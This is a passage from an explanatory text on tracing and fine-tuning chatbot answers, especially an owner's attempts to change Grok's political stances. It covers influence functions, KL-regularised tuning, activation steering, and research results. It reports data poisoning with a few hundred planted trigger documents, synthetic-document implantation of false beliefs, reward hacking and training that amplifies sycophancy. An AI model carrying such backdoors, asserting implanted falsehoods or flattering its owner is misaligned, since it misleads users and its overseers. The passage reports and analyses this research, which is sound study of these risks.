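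1. The software splits the model's answer into tokens and finds every run of them that also appears, word for word, in the training text. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the software drops any run that sits inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs. To do this, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a run and prefers the lowest products, which belong to long runs and unusual words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the test, keeps 23 runs.
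3. For each run, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and also extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and the whole answer.

The first step is fast because the developer has indexed the text in advance. The index lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To look up part of an answer, the software finds where that part would go in the list. The longest match must be one of the two neighbouring entries, so the software only needs to check those two. Finding that place takes about 42 steps if each step halves the remaining list, since 2⁴² is roughly 4.4 trillion.

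This is useful for checking facts. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data and showed the documents containing them, usually with a link to the original web page. An owner could trace a sentence about voter fraud the same way and find that the wording came from, say, a news agency report.

He couldn't conclude that the report caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes, or even as supporting evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes further and describes the process as enabling the "attribution of memorised content", but its own example supports their caution. For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the tool reports "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne" as two separate matches.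 Presumably no single document contained the whole sentence, or the tool would have reported one longer match. The model could also have learned about her career from many documents that contain neither fragment.

Paraphrasing also makes training data hard to trace. "Biden won the election" and "Trump lost to Biden" report the same result, but a word-for-word search for one won't find the other. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar weakness in computer code by renaming variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on extracts of 7 tokens, but on extracts longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared. The same thing probably happens with political prose,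 because journalists constantly reword each other.

Ten sampled documents also don't show how often the training text supports a claim. The tool will find passages supporting both the official result and the owner's version, even if one is twenty times as common as the other. To compare them, an owner would have to count the passages supporting each, including paraphrases.

### Estimating what a document changed

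What the owner really wants to know is whether the model would still contradict him if certain documents had been missing. Researchers call the difference a document makes its influence. Let p be the probability that the trained model gives the answer, and q the probability that an otherwise identical model gives it after training without document d. Then

influence of d = log p − log q

Measuring this exactly means training the model again without d. To do it for every document, the developer would have to train the model 3.2 billion more times. Influence functions estimate the result from the existing model instead. For each document, the software computes a gradient, which is a list with one number for every weight in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the penalty on that document would change if the weight rose slightly. The software does the same for the answer, then combines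 the two:

influence of d ≈ (1/n) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here n is the number of documents, g is a gradient, and H is a table of how the gradients change as the weights change. The small T means the software multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A document gets a high score if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely, even if the two share no phrases.

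Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for training data on the scale of 3.2 billion documents. For a model with 32 billion weights, each document's gradient has 32 billion numbers, so the gradients of all the documents would contain about 10²⁰ numbers, and the matrix H would be even bigger. Developers can compress the gradients or examine only some of the documents, but then the estimates become less exact.

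It is also difficult to check whether an estimate is right. In the test used in *TRAK* (2023), researchers train a model on a set of abstracts and pick out facts that it gets right only after that training. A tracing method scores well if it finds the abstracts that express those facts. This is a reasonable test of whether the method finds relevant text, but the model may not have learned a fact from a particular abstract that expresses it. Checking that requires training the model again without the abstract.

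For a widely reported fact, even perfect estimates of each document's influence would probably disappoint an owner. In the earlier example, with a million passages for claim A and 50,000 for claim B, removing one of the million would lower A's probability by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Each document would have almost no influence, although together they produce the answer. The owner gets a better explanation by asking about groups of documents, such as whether the model would still give this answer without any articles from a particular set of newspapers. A developer could test this by training two smaller models, one with the articles and one without, though the result might not carry over to the full-sized model.

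A sensible investigation would begin with retrieval, because the developer can simply save a copy of what the software retrieved for each question.

### Text that nobody noticed

Developers can also sample their data, as Ceron and colleagues did because the full datasets were too large to analyse. Sampling estimates the overall mix of documents well, but it can easily miss a tiny fraction of documents that makes up a large share of the training data on one subject.

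The state media text that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX was concentrated in documents about particular Chinese leaders or institutions. Its share of those documents was up to nearly fifteen times its share of the Chinese documents as a whole, which was under 2%. Someone reviewing a table of the collection's contents might well have ignored the overall figure. Blocking a list of websites wouldn't have removed most of the text, because it had spread so widely to other sites. Waight and colleagues could find the text on those sites because they already had examples of state media and could search for long strings of the same words. Word matching works much better for checking a suspicion like theirs than for answering an open question about why a model gave a particular answer.

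The number of documents involved can be far smaller. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere reported in 2025 that a few hundred planted documents could teach a model a narrow behaviour, such as producing gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The number needed stayed nearly constant as the models and their training collections grew. Inspecting a random sample would very likely miss them. If 250 were hidden among 3.2 billion documents, a sample of 500,000 would have only about a 4% chance of containing even one.

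The effect of a planted trigger phrase does not show that a few hundred articles could make a model agree with its owner about everything, or that a few hundred hostile ones explain why it doesn't. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so the planted documents are practically the only evidence of what follows it, and adding more ordinary text hardly weakens their influence.

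A claim about tariffs or an election competes with everything else in the collection on that subject. In the example with 1,000,000 passages against the owner's claim and 50,000 for it, adding 250 more in its favor would raise its probability from 4.76% to 4.78%. A general outlook is even harder to change because it appears in answers on many subjects and in many wordings, each with its own body of text. Real models don't follow the simple frequency formula exactly, but the difference between the two cases is very large.

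If an owner's claim concerns an obscure company or a minor official, there may be only a few dozen pages about it, and a modest number of new ones could plausibly change the answer. That is much less likely for claims about Musk or Trump, who are among the most written-about people in the world.

### Asking the chatbot

The proper methods for inspecting and tracing training data are slow or unavailable, so people often ask the chatbot instead. In 2025, Grok replied to users on X that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, but that it put truth ahead of ideology. Such a reply sounds like a first-hand account of the training.

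Training changes a model's weights without giving the model any memory of the process. The model doesn't keep the documents, the instructions to the raters or the developer's reasons for choosing them. When someone asks Grok about its training, it generates a likely answer, as it does for any other question. It can draw on news reports of Musk's complaints about Grok and his promises to fix it, and on users' discussions of them on X, which Grok may search before replying. The question may also suggest the answer, particularly if the user asks why xAI failed to make Grok conservative. Even Grok's claim to value truth over ideology is close to how xAI advertises the product.

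Grok could therefore give this answer whether xAI had tried to move it to the right and failed, had partly succeeded, or had done nothing beyond attracting articles about Musk's intentions. The answer is about equally likely in all three cases, so it does little to show which one happened. It may still be true, but the evidence for it is Musk's public promise to retrain Grok, and Grok's answer adds almost nothing to that.

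Unlike training data, the instructions in a system prompt are part of the model's input, so the model can copy them out. Outsiders can sometimes check the copy against a published version. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) notes that xAI now publishes Grok's prompts, but criticises the company for concentrating on these and neglecting the training data. A model can still refuse to repeat its instructions, as America.gov did, or invent some. Even an accurate copy would leave out everything that happened during training.

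Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also objects to owners who talk as though their models had instincts. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Musk attributed them to a model "too eager to please and easy to manipulate". His explanation describes how Grok behaved but doesn't identify which documents, ratings or instructions caused it. Babuschkin's remark about ChatGPT answers in the training data is better evidence, because he worked at xAI and named a specific cause that the company could check. But he was defending his employer's product, and xAI hasn't published the data that would show whether he was right.

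## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place

An owner who can't find out which documents produced an unwelcome answer can still try to train the model to give a different one. Developers mostly do this by fine-tuning the model on example answers, ratings, or both in turn.

### Example answers

To tune on example answers, the developer collects questions together with the answers it wants. The software then charges the model the same penalty as in pre-training, but only for the tokens of the answers:

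L = −(average over the examples) log p(answer | question)

If nine out of ten example answers to a question about tariffs make the owner's claim and one denies it, fine-tuning pushes the model towards making the claim 90% of the time. The million passages that deny the claim in the earlier example don't count towards this percentage, because fine-tuning doesn't use them. A few thousand examples can therefore change an answer that would have taken 950,000 new passages to change during pre-training.

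Text from earlier training still affects a model's answers after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from the weights that text helped to form. Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the new examples. A question unlike any of those examples will often get the same answer as before, although fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects the examples never mention.

### Ratings

Writing thousands of good answers is slow, and judging which of two answers is better is easier. In tuning on ratings, the model writes several answers to each question and raters compare them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and give any answer a score, called the reward. The developer then trains the original model to write answers with high rewards.

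With nothing else in the objective, the model could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out, therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise: average r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, and π(y) is the tuned model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the tuned model gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the tuned model is penalized for diverging from the starting model.

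The solution takes only a few steps. Both terms are averages over the tuned model's answers, so together they are the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Making that as large as possible is the same as making the average of

log [π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

as small as possible. Dividing the bottom of the fraction by Z, its total over all answers, turns it into a set of probabilities. The average is then the KL divergence between π and those probabilities, minus the constant log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the best tuned model is

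π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as updating a prior belief, with the starting model as the prior and the rewards as the evidence. Tuning therefore rescales the probabilities learned in pre-training instead of learning new ones from scratch.

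Suppose the starting model gives answer A, which the owner rejects, 98% of the time and the owner's answer B 2% of the time. That makes odds of 49 to 1 against the owner. Z cancels when one answer is divided by the other, which leaves

new odds of B = (1/49) × exp((r_B − r_A)/β)

For even odds, the exponential has to equal 49, so B needs a reward advantage of β × log 49, or about 3.9β. For B to reach a 90% share, or odds of 9 to 1, the exponential has to equal 441, which requires an advantage of about 6.1β. A 99% share requires about 8.5β. Raising B from 2% to 50% therefore takes a larger increase in reward advantage than raising it from 50% to 90%.

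Training stops with B at 50%, even though B has the higher reward, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the average reward. At an advantage of 3.9β, moving B from 2% to 50% raises the average reward by about 1.9β and adds a penalty of 1.3β, for a net gain of 0.6β. Moving it from 2% to 90% would raise the average reward by 3.4β but add a penalty of 3.2β, for a net gain of only about 0.2β.

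How hard it is to get an advantage of 3.9β depends on the raters and on β. The usual reward model sets the difference between two rewards to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If 75% of raters prefer B, for example, the odds are 3 to 1 and the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1. Starting from 2%, the formula then gives these shares for the owner's answer:

| Raters who prefer the owner's answer | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
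|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 3% | 7% | 54% |
| 75% | 6% | 44% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 16% | 97% | over 99.9% |

With β at 1, the model still contradicts its owner most of the time, even when nine in ten raters side with the owner. With β at 0.1, an answer that a quarter of the raters preferred almost disappears. An owner who adjusts β without checking the results could quickly go from seeing no effect to overshooting.

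It is harder to train in an answer that the starting model almost never gives. If the model gives it one time in a million, raising it to even odds would take an advantage of 13.8β. In practice, the raters would probably never see the answer, because they only compare what the model writes. Tuning on examples first avoids this problem by making the answer common enough to rate.

The formula applies whether or not the raters are right, and they don't have to be people. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that it also covers tuning in which a program checks each answer, a method developers use for mathematics problems, and that only the source of the reward differs. The calculation would be the same whether an owner rewarded agreement with the official price statistics or with its own press releases.

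In practice, tuning only approximates this solution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a common tuning method, as an approximate way of reaching it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula so that the developer can train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods change weights that the model uses for every question, whereas the formula treats each question separately.

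### What a stronger push costs

An owner who still gets the wrong answer can lower β, which usually raises the reward model's scores but may not improve the quality they are meant to measure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares lowering β with tuning in several rounds, each starting from the model produced by the last. In the formula, k rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/k, so four rounds with an advantage of about β each would bring the owner's answer to even odds. In the experiments, both methods reached similar reward model scores, but lowering β gave a significantly lower true reward.

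Strong fine-tuning can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy the training objective by concentrating on a few high-scoring answers and leaving out other acceptable ones, and that tuning on ratings often has this result. On a disputed subject such as tariffs, the model might drop the qualifications first.

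Stronger optimization can even reverse the effect, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows with a simple model. For example, suppose an AI agrees with its owner half the time. Answers that agree all get a reward of 1. Most answers that disagree get 0, but one in a hundred is so well argued that raters give it 3. At β = 1, the share of answers that agree rises from 50% to about 70%. At β = ⅓, which means stronger optimization, it falls to about 20%, because training weights answers exponentially by reward and the rare excellent answers then count for more than all the others together. The owner would have got more agreement by optimizing less, or by telling raters to mark down well-argued disagreement too, though that would clearly reduce accuracy.

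Fine-tuning can make a model's answers inconsistent because the model starts with separate odds for its answers to each question, and changing them for one question may not change them for another. If raters only see "Who won the 2020 election?", tuning may leave a model that names Trump as the winner but still answers 306 when asked how many electoral votes Biden got.

### Elasticity

Even when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, the change may not last through the next round of training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that tuned models are elastic, meaning that a small amount of further training can return them towards their pre-trained behaviour.

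In this argument, a language model is a program for compressing text. A good compressor gives likely text short codes, and the ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. The total code length is the training penalty in different units, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. But a model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to compress a huge collection and a small one together, the total is shortest when the model fits the huge one closely and the small one less well.

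Ji and colleagues then add a third dataset, much smaller than the pre-training text or the tuning data, and derive how the model's fit to those two changes. The fit to each gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft spring (the tuning data) much further than the stiff one (the pre-training text). If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training text as tuning data, a little new training would spoil the effect of the tuning about 10,000 times as fast as it spoils what the model learned in pre-training.

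That figure depends on the theory's assumptions. The proof requires the text to follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also describes a model trained on all three collections together, whereas developers train on them one after another.

The experiments don't depend on the proof. In one set, Ji and colleagues tuned three Llama base models on three datasets, saving a copy after each third of a dataset. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. The later copies had a lower training penalty in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from about 0.1 to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions used different answers, so part of the gap may only mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

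The other experiments looked for a rebound. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe replies to users. Models trained on more positive examples started out more positive, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep part as the model returning to its pre-training behaviour, and the flat part as resistance to leaving it again. The flattening is weaker evidence than the lower final scores of the models given more positive examples, because most scores flatten as a model gets close to what its new examples teach.

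The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models, which were tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also steeper after more pre-training, in versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If these trends continue, the models behind commercial answer engines should be even more elastic, though that prediction extrapolates far beyond the small models tested. Grok 4.5, for example, trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

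None of these experiments tested political views. Film reviews have two opposite tones, and the later examples directly reversed the earlier ones. An owner's next round of training would more likely be about coding or customer service, and it's unknown whether that would weaken a stance on tariffs. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so a stance that tuning has produced won't wear off in conversation. A rebound would be a return to whatever the base model did, which needn't be a move to the left, since studies disagree about which way base models lean.

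### Partisan structure beneath balanced answers

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines politics by comparing the two published versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B: the base model and the Instruct version, which Meta had tuned on example answers and preferences.

A model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a simple classifier on the activations at layer 18 of the Instruct model's 32. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, the classifier scores the Republican one higher 93.5% of the time. The classifier's weights define a direction in the activations, so any text can be given a partisan score based on how far its activations lie along that direction.

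She then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences to complete. The base model tended to write from whatever viewpoint the opening suggested. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own words and "The ACLU fights for" as though it were the civil liberties group. It wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster and that Trump's presidency had been a disaster for the environment. The Instruct model described the organisations from outside and listed arguments on each side. Its partisan scores covered less than a quarter of the base model's range.

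To see what had changed inside the model, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable theme. She read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and picked out five features with clear political content, such as attacks on Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. Some of the 84 openings activated these features in the base model, but none activated any of them in the Instruct model.

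Tam also altered the activations directly, adding a feature's direction to layer 18 at various strengths while each model was writing. When she added the anti-Biden feature at high strength, the base model wrote that federal diversity programmes are "a joke", and with the progressive feature it called them "a moral imperative". The Instruct model gave a neutral description both times. She concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to what the model writes.

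Tam explains that the partisan score moved by the same amount in both models because she added the same quantity to each, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Better evidence is that the classifier can still sort tweets by party from the Instruct model's activations. In her earlier work, pushing that model along the whole partisan direction also reversed its stance on some questions, though not always the way she expected. However, a model can tell the parties apart without holding a view. It needs some such ability to attribute a claim to the right politician, and no owner would want to lose that.

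Tam studied one fairly small model, and she expects Grok, which was designed to have a distinctive editorial voice, to differ internally. An owner who downloads Llama may find its neutral manner easier to remove than it looks, but the base model had no consistent political position to recover.

Her results also complicate the usual finding that tuned models lean left. She suggests that the lean may come partly from tests that force a model to agree or disagree, because the Instruct model stayed balanced when it could write freely. According to a summary by Gurgurov and colleagues, a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues found nearly the opposite in two other models. Those models expressed more opinions, mostly right-libertarian ones, when asked open questions, and often gave neutral answers or refused when given multiple choice.

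### Moving political answers anyway

Models can resist attempts to change their political answers, but fine-tuning has changed those answers in several studies. Gurgurov and colleagues cite Rozado (2024), who found that tuning on a limited amount of political text could steer a model's ideology. Agiza and colleagues (2024) confirmed this with a method that requires less computing because it adjusts only a small part of the model.

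Gurgurov and colleagues themselves steered the tuned Llama 3.1 8B without changing its weights. They worked on attention heads, the parts of each layer that control which earlier words the model draws on. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every head, train a classifier to tell liberal from conservative text, using 1,280 samples of each, and keep the 256 heads where it works best. That is a quarter of all the heads.
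2. For each of these heads, average its activations over the liberal samples and over the conservative samples, and take the difference as its steering direction.
3. While the model is answering, add a multiple of that direction to the head's output.

Directions from English text moved the model's English answers to the political compass test towards whichever side the researchers chose, under all 11 wordings of the instructions. The same directions also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

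Tam's pushes had little effect on what is apparently the same model, but she mostly pushed one feature at a time in a single layer. She also let the model write freely, while Gurgurov and colleagues made it choose from four options. Either difference could explain the result.

Steering made the model's answers less usable in some languages. In Turkish, steering towards liberal views at medium strength raised the number of useless answers to the 62 statements from under 1 to about 33. In Romanian, steering at the highest strength raised it from about 3 to more than 34 in both directions. The English answers stayed almost entirely usable, so an owner who only checked English might never notice the damage. An owner who rents a model can't use this method, because it needs access to the model's activations.

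### Implanting a false fact

An owner who wants to end a contradiction usually needs the model to assert a particular claim, not just shift its ideology. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well training can make a model believe false claims. They say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim like other things it has learned. The model should use the claim in related tasks and maintain it when challenged, and its activations for the claim should resemble those for true statements.

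Slocum and colleagues mainly use synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes a detailed account of a world in which the false claim is true, then writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They put a masked tag at the start of each document, mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. Without the web pages and the tag, the model brought up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions, which is overshoot in breadth.

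They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in four groups:

| Kind of claim | Example | Under questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held |
| Plausible but false earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held |
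| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed |

Slocum and colleagues questioned the tuned model fairly hard. They told it that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They had it look for errors in a text that contained the claim. They also had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim for four turns, and the tuned model often argued back with details from its invented documents. Longer reasoning did little to dislodge the claims either. When they trained Qwen3-32B to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, its reasoning mentioned the common advice of 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. Under the same pressure, models were much more likely to abandon claims that appeared only in the prompt.

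Fine-tuning on the gravity claim partly failed. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A user could get either answer depending on how the question came up.

An owner's claim about last month's prices would probably belong with the events after the training text ends, because the model has learned nothing that contradicts it. "Trump won the 2020 election" looks much more like the gravity claim, because it conflicts with a huge body of text on court cases, vote counts and Biden's presidency. Slocum and colleagues didn't test the election claim, and they warn that their results cover isolated facts and may not carry over to values or to large systems of connected beliefs. The election claim is clearly part of such a system, since accepting it changes the account of what followed.

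Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar boundary in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but learning to do it still made its behaviour worse in general, which the documents should have prevented. In their experiments, such documents worked predictably when they created a new association, but not when they had to override an old one.

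Implanting a fact can also damage the model in other ways. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites evidence that the method harms general ability and the coherence of a model's preferences. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found no measurable loss on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But their models, each taught one false fact with 10,000 documents, became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. An answer engine with this fault might make things up more often, even if it contradicted its owner less.

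Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single small model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. The training documents covered thousands of false facts, each of which appeared in that part of the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that adopted the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. Compared with models trained on a single false fact, this model retained more of its knowledge of what is true but abandoned the supplied fact more readily when challenged. An owner whose claims change every week could update the prompt instead of retraining the model each time, which would be much cheaper.

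### Grok 4.20 and "stolen land"

In February 2026, Musk announced what looked like a success of this kind. According to Newsmax's *Musk* (2026), xAI began a test release of a new Grok on 17 February, and the next day he posted screenshots comparing it with its rivals. One question was whether America is on stolen land. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reports that he wrote "Grok 4.20 is BASED" and called it the "only AI that doesn't equivocate".

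Grok's answer in the screenshot began with "No" but added that the United States is "not simply" on stolen land, and that the phrase oversimplifies a long history of treaties, wars and migration. ChatGPT's short answer was yes. Claude's answer described the question as contested and gave both sides, though Fox News counts it as a yes in the end. Gemini's answer described the matter as complex.

Landymore and his colleagues at Futurism put a similar question to Grok for *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn’t Built on Stolen Land*, his report on the post. The answer was that the country was "largely built on lands" that Indigenous peoples had controlled, and that many historians and legal scholars describe much of the acquisition as theft, coercion or treaty violation.

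The two answers differ less than the headlines suggest. Much of the disagreement is about what "stolen" means, and someone could accept both "not simply stolen" and "many scholars call it theft". But their emphasis is opposite, so a user who saw only one answer would get a different impression of Grok from a user who saw only the other.

The cause of the difference isn't public. xAI may have tuned the new version on ratings that favoured a flat "No", but left the other answer likely enough to appear when the question was worded differently. The reporters may also have reached an older version during the test release, Grok may have found different web pages, or the randomness in how it chooses words may have produced a different answer. Musk had promised weekly changes, so the model or its system prompt could have changed between the two conversations. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that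 the company had "engineered" Grok 4.20 to pursue "maximum truth", but didn't say how.

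## How tuning on one subject shifts answers on others

If xAI did tune Grok 4.20 to answer "No" to questions about stolen land, the training may also have changed its answers about policing or vaccines, because the model uses the same weights to answer questions on different subjects. Some weights may matter only for the subject of the training examples, while others affect something broader, such as whether the model writes like a conservative economist.

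Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers as a conservative would 10% of the time and as other people would 90% of the time. Conservatives call for lower taxes in 90% of their answers, and the others do so in 30%. Because conservatives are three times as likely to call for lower taxes, each example answer that does so triples the odds that the speaker is conservative. Five such examples raise the odds from 1:9 to 27:1, a 96% probability. If conservatives favour longer prison sentences 80% of the time and the others 20%, the share of the model's answers favouring them rises from 26% to 78%, although none of the examples mentioned crime.

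Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but experiments have produced results that look a lot like it.

### Two hundred questions about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of harmless-looking answers. The main sets pair the same 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose. For example, the right-leaning answer on the best tax base favours taxing consumption, while the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth. The researchers used keyword filters and a manual review to keep other subjects out.

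They then asked each tuned model about ten other subjects. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge, scoring every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question, the shift is

Δ = average score of the tuned model − average score of the original model

A negative shift is a move to the right. Graham and colleagues use "ideological generalisation" for the way tuning on one subject shifts answers on others, and "breadth" for the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

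On 25 economics questions that weren't in the training set, the right-leaning model shifted by −0.23 and the left-leaning one by +0.26. Both also moved on all ten other subjects, including these five:

| Subject | Right-leaning, academic | Right-leaning, conversational | Right-leaning, business advice | Left-leaning, academic | Balanced, academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | −0.12 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
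| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.20 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.16 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.09 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The right-leaning academic answers moved the model at least as far on crime as on economics. Its answers about hobbies and games barely changed. Even the balanced answers pushed the model slightly to the right, probably because GPT-4.1 started out left of centre. Every shift in the table is statistically significant, but the tests only account for variation between questions. Graham and colleagues trained one model per dataset, so another training run could give somewhat different numbers.

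The conversational set contains the same content in ChatGPT's usual style. The business set has only 62 questions, on practical matters such as portfolios and pricing. Its right- and left-leaning versions still produced 73% and 78% of the average shift from the academic sets. Another set has 50 answers to workplace questions in the style of a human resources consultant. One advises against making everyone return to the office full-time because this would be harder on carers and disabled staff. The workplace set moved the model left by 0.15 on average, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

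A language model used as a judge could be biased, so Graham and colleagues also gave the models 159 forced choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The right-leaning model chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the left-leaning one 84%. The effect looks smaller on 1,506 questions from American opinion polls. The original model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans by 0.047, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a group. Left-leaning tuning increased this gap to 0.072. Right-leaning tuning reduced it to 0.008, which removed most of the lean towards Democrats but didn't create one towards Republicans.

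Repeating the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 produced smaller shifts, −0.04 after tuning on right-leaning answers and +0.09 after tuning on left-leaning ones. Graham and colleagues call this consistent with the main result, but tuning on balanced answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so only the leftward shift is convincing for Gemma.

### Prompting with the same examples

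An owner could try to preview these side effects before paying for training by putting some of the examples in a prompt. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to continue with the same values on all topics. They call the difference between the shift from tuning and the shift from this prompt "amplification".

On economics, prompting produced most of the shift that tuning did. The right-leaning prompt shifted answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 from tuning, and the left-leaning prompt shifted them by +0.17, compared with +0.24. (These figures come from a separate set of runs.) On the ten other subjects, the left-leaning prompt produced an average shift of about +0.15, compared with +0.21 from tuning, while the right-leaning prompt produced −0.01, compared with −0.21.

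Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting a model with examples predicts which way tuning on them will move it. That holds for the left-leaning examples but not really for the right-leaning ones. On crime, prompting with the right-leaning examples moved the model 0.07 to the left, while tuning on the same examples moved it 0.28 to the right.

### Extreme answers

Tuning on economics also produced extreme answers to questions about other subjects. Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", and collected 20 answers to each. The original model gave no extreme answers. The right-leaning academic model gave them 28% of the time, though with only eight questions the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 48%. On the question about Jewish people, 70% of its answers were extreme. The left-leaning model gave one extreme answer out of 160.

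Right-leaning tuning raised the average extremity score on 85 pointed questions about far-right ideas from 0.09 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning tuning raised the score on 85 pointed questions about far-left ideas from 0.11 to 0.37. Many of these questions invite extreme answers, for example by asking for the best case for violent revolution, so the open questions are better evidence of what the model would produce without such prompting.

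Calling an answer "extreme" is a judgment. One answer Graham and colleagues list is that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages, a claim economists debate. Others are well outside ordinary politics. For example, when asked about the writer Charles Murray, the conversational right-leaning model attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people to genes.

Musical taste had an even stronger effect. After 100 answers in the voice of a conservative country music fan, GPT-4.1 gave extreme answers to 51% of the open questions. But not every cultural preference has this effect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tuned one copy of a Qwen model to prefer teams from coastal parts of the United States and another to prefer teams from southern parts. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the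 second more conservative. Neither shift appeared on nine questions chosen in advance, although both models occasionally gave "radical" answers. Graham and colleagues cite this paper as showing that sports preferences shift political beliefs, which overstates Terry's result. The difference between the two experiments may be that a team preference alone reveals too little about the speaker, whereas the country fan also complains about filthy lyrics.

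### Emergent misalignment

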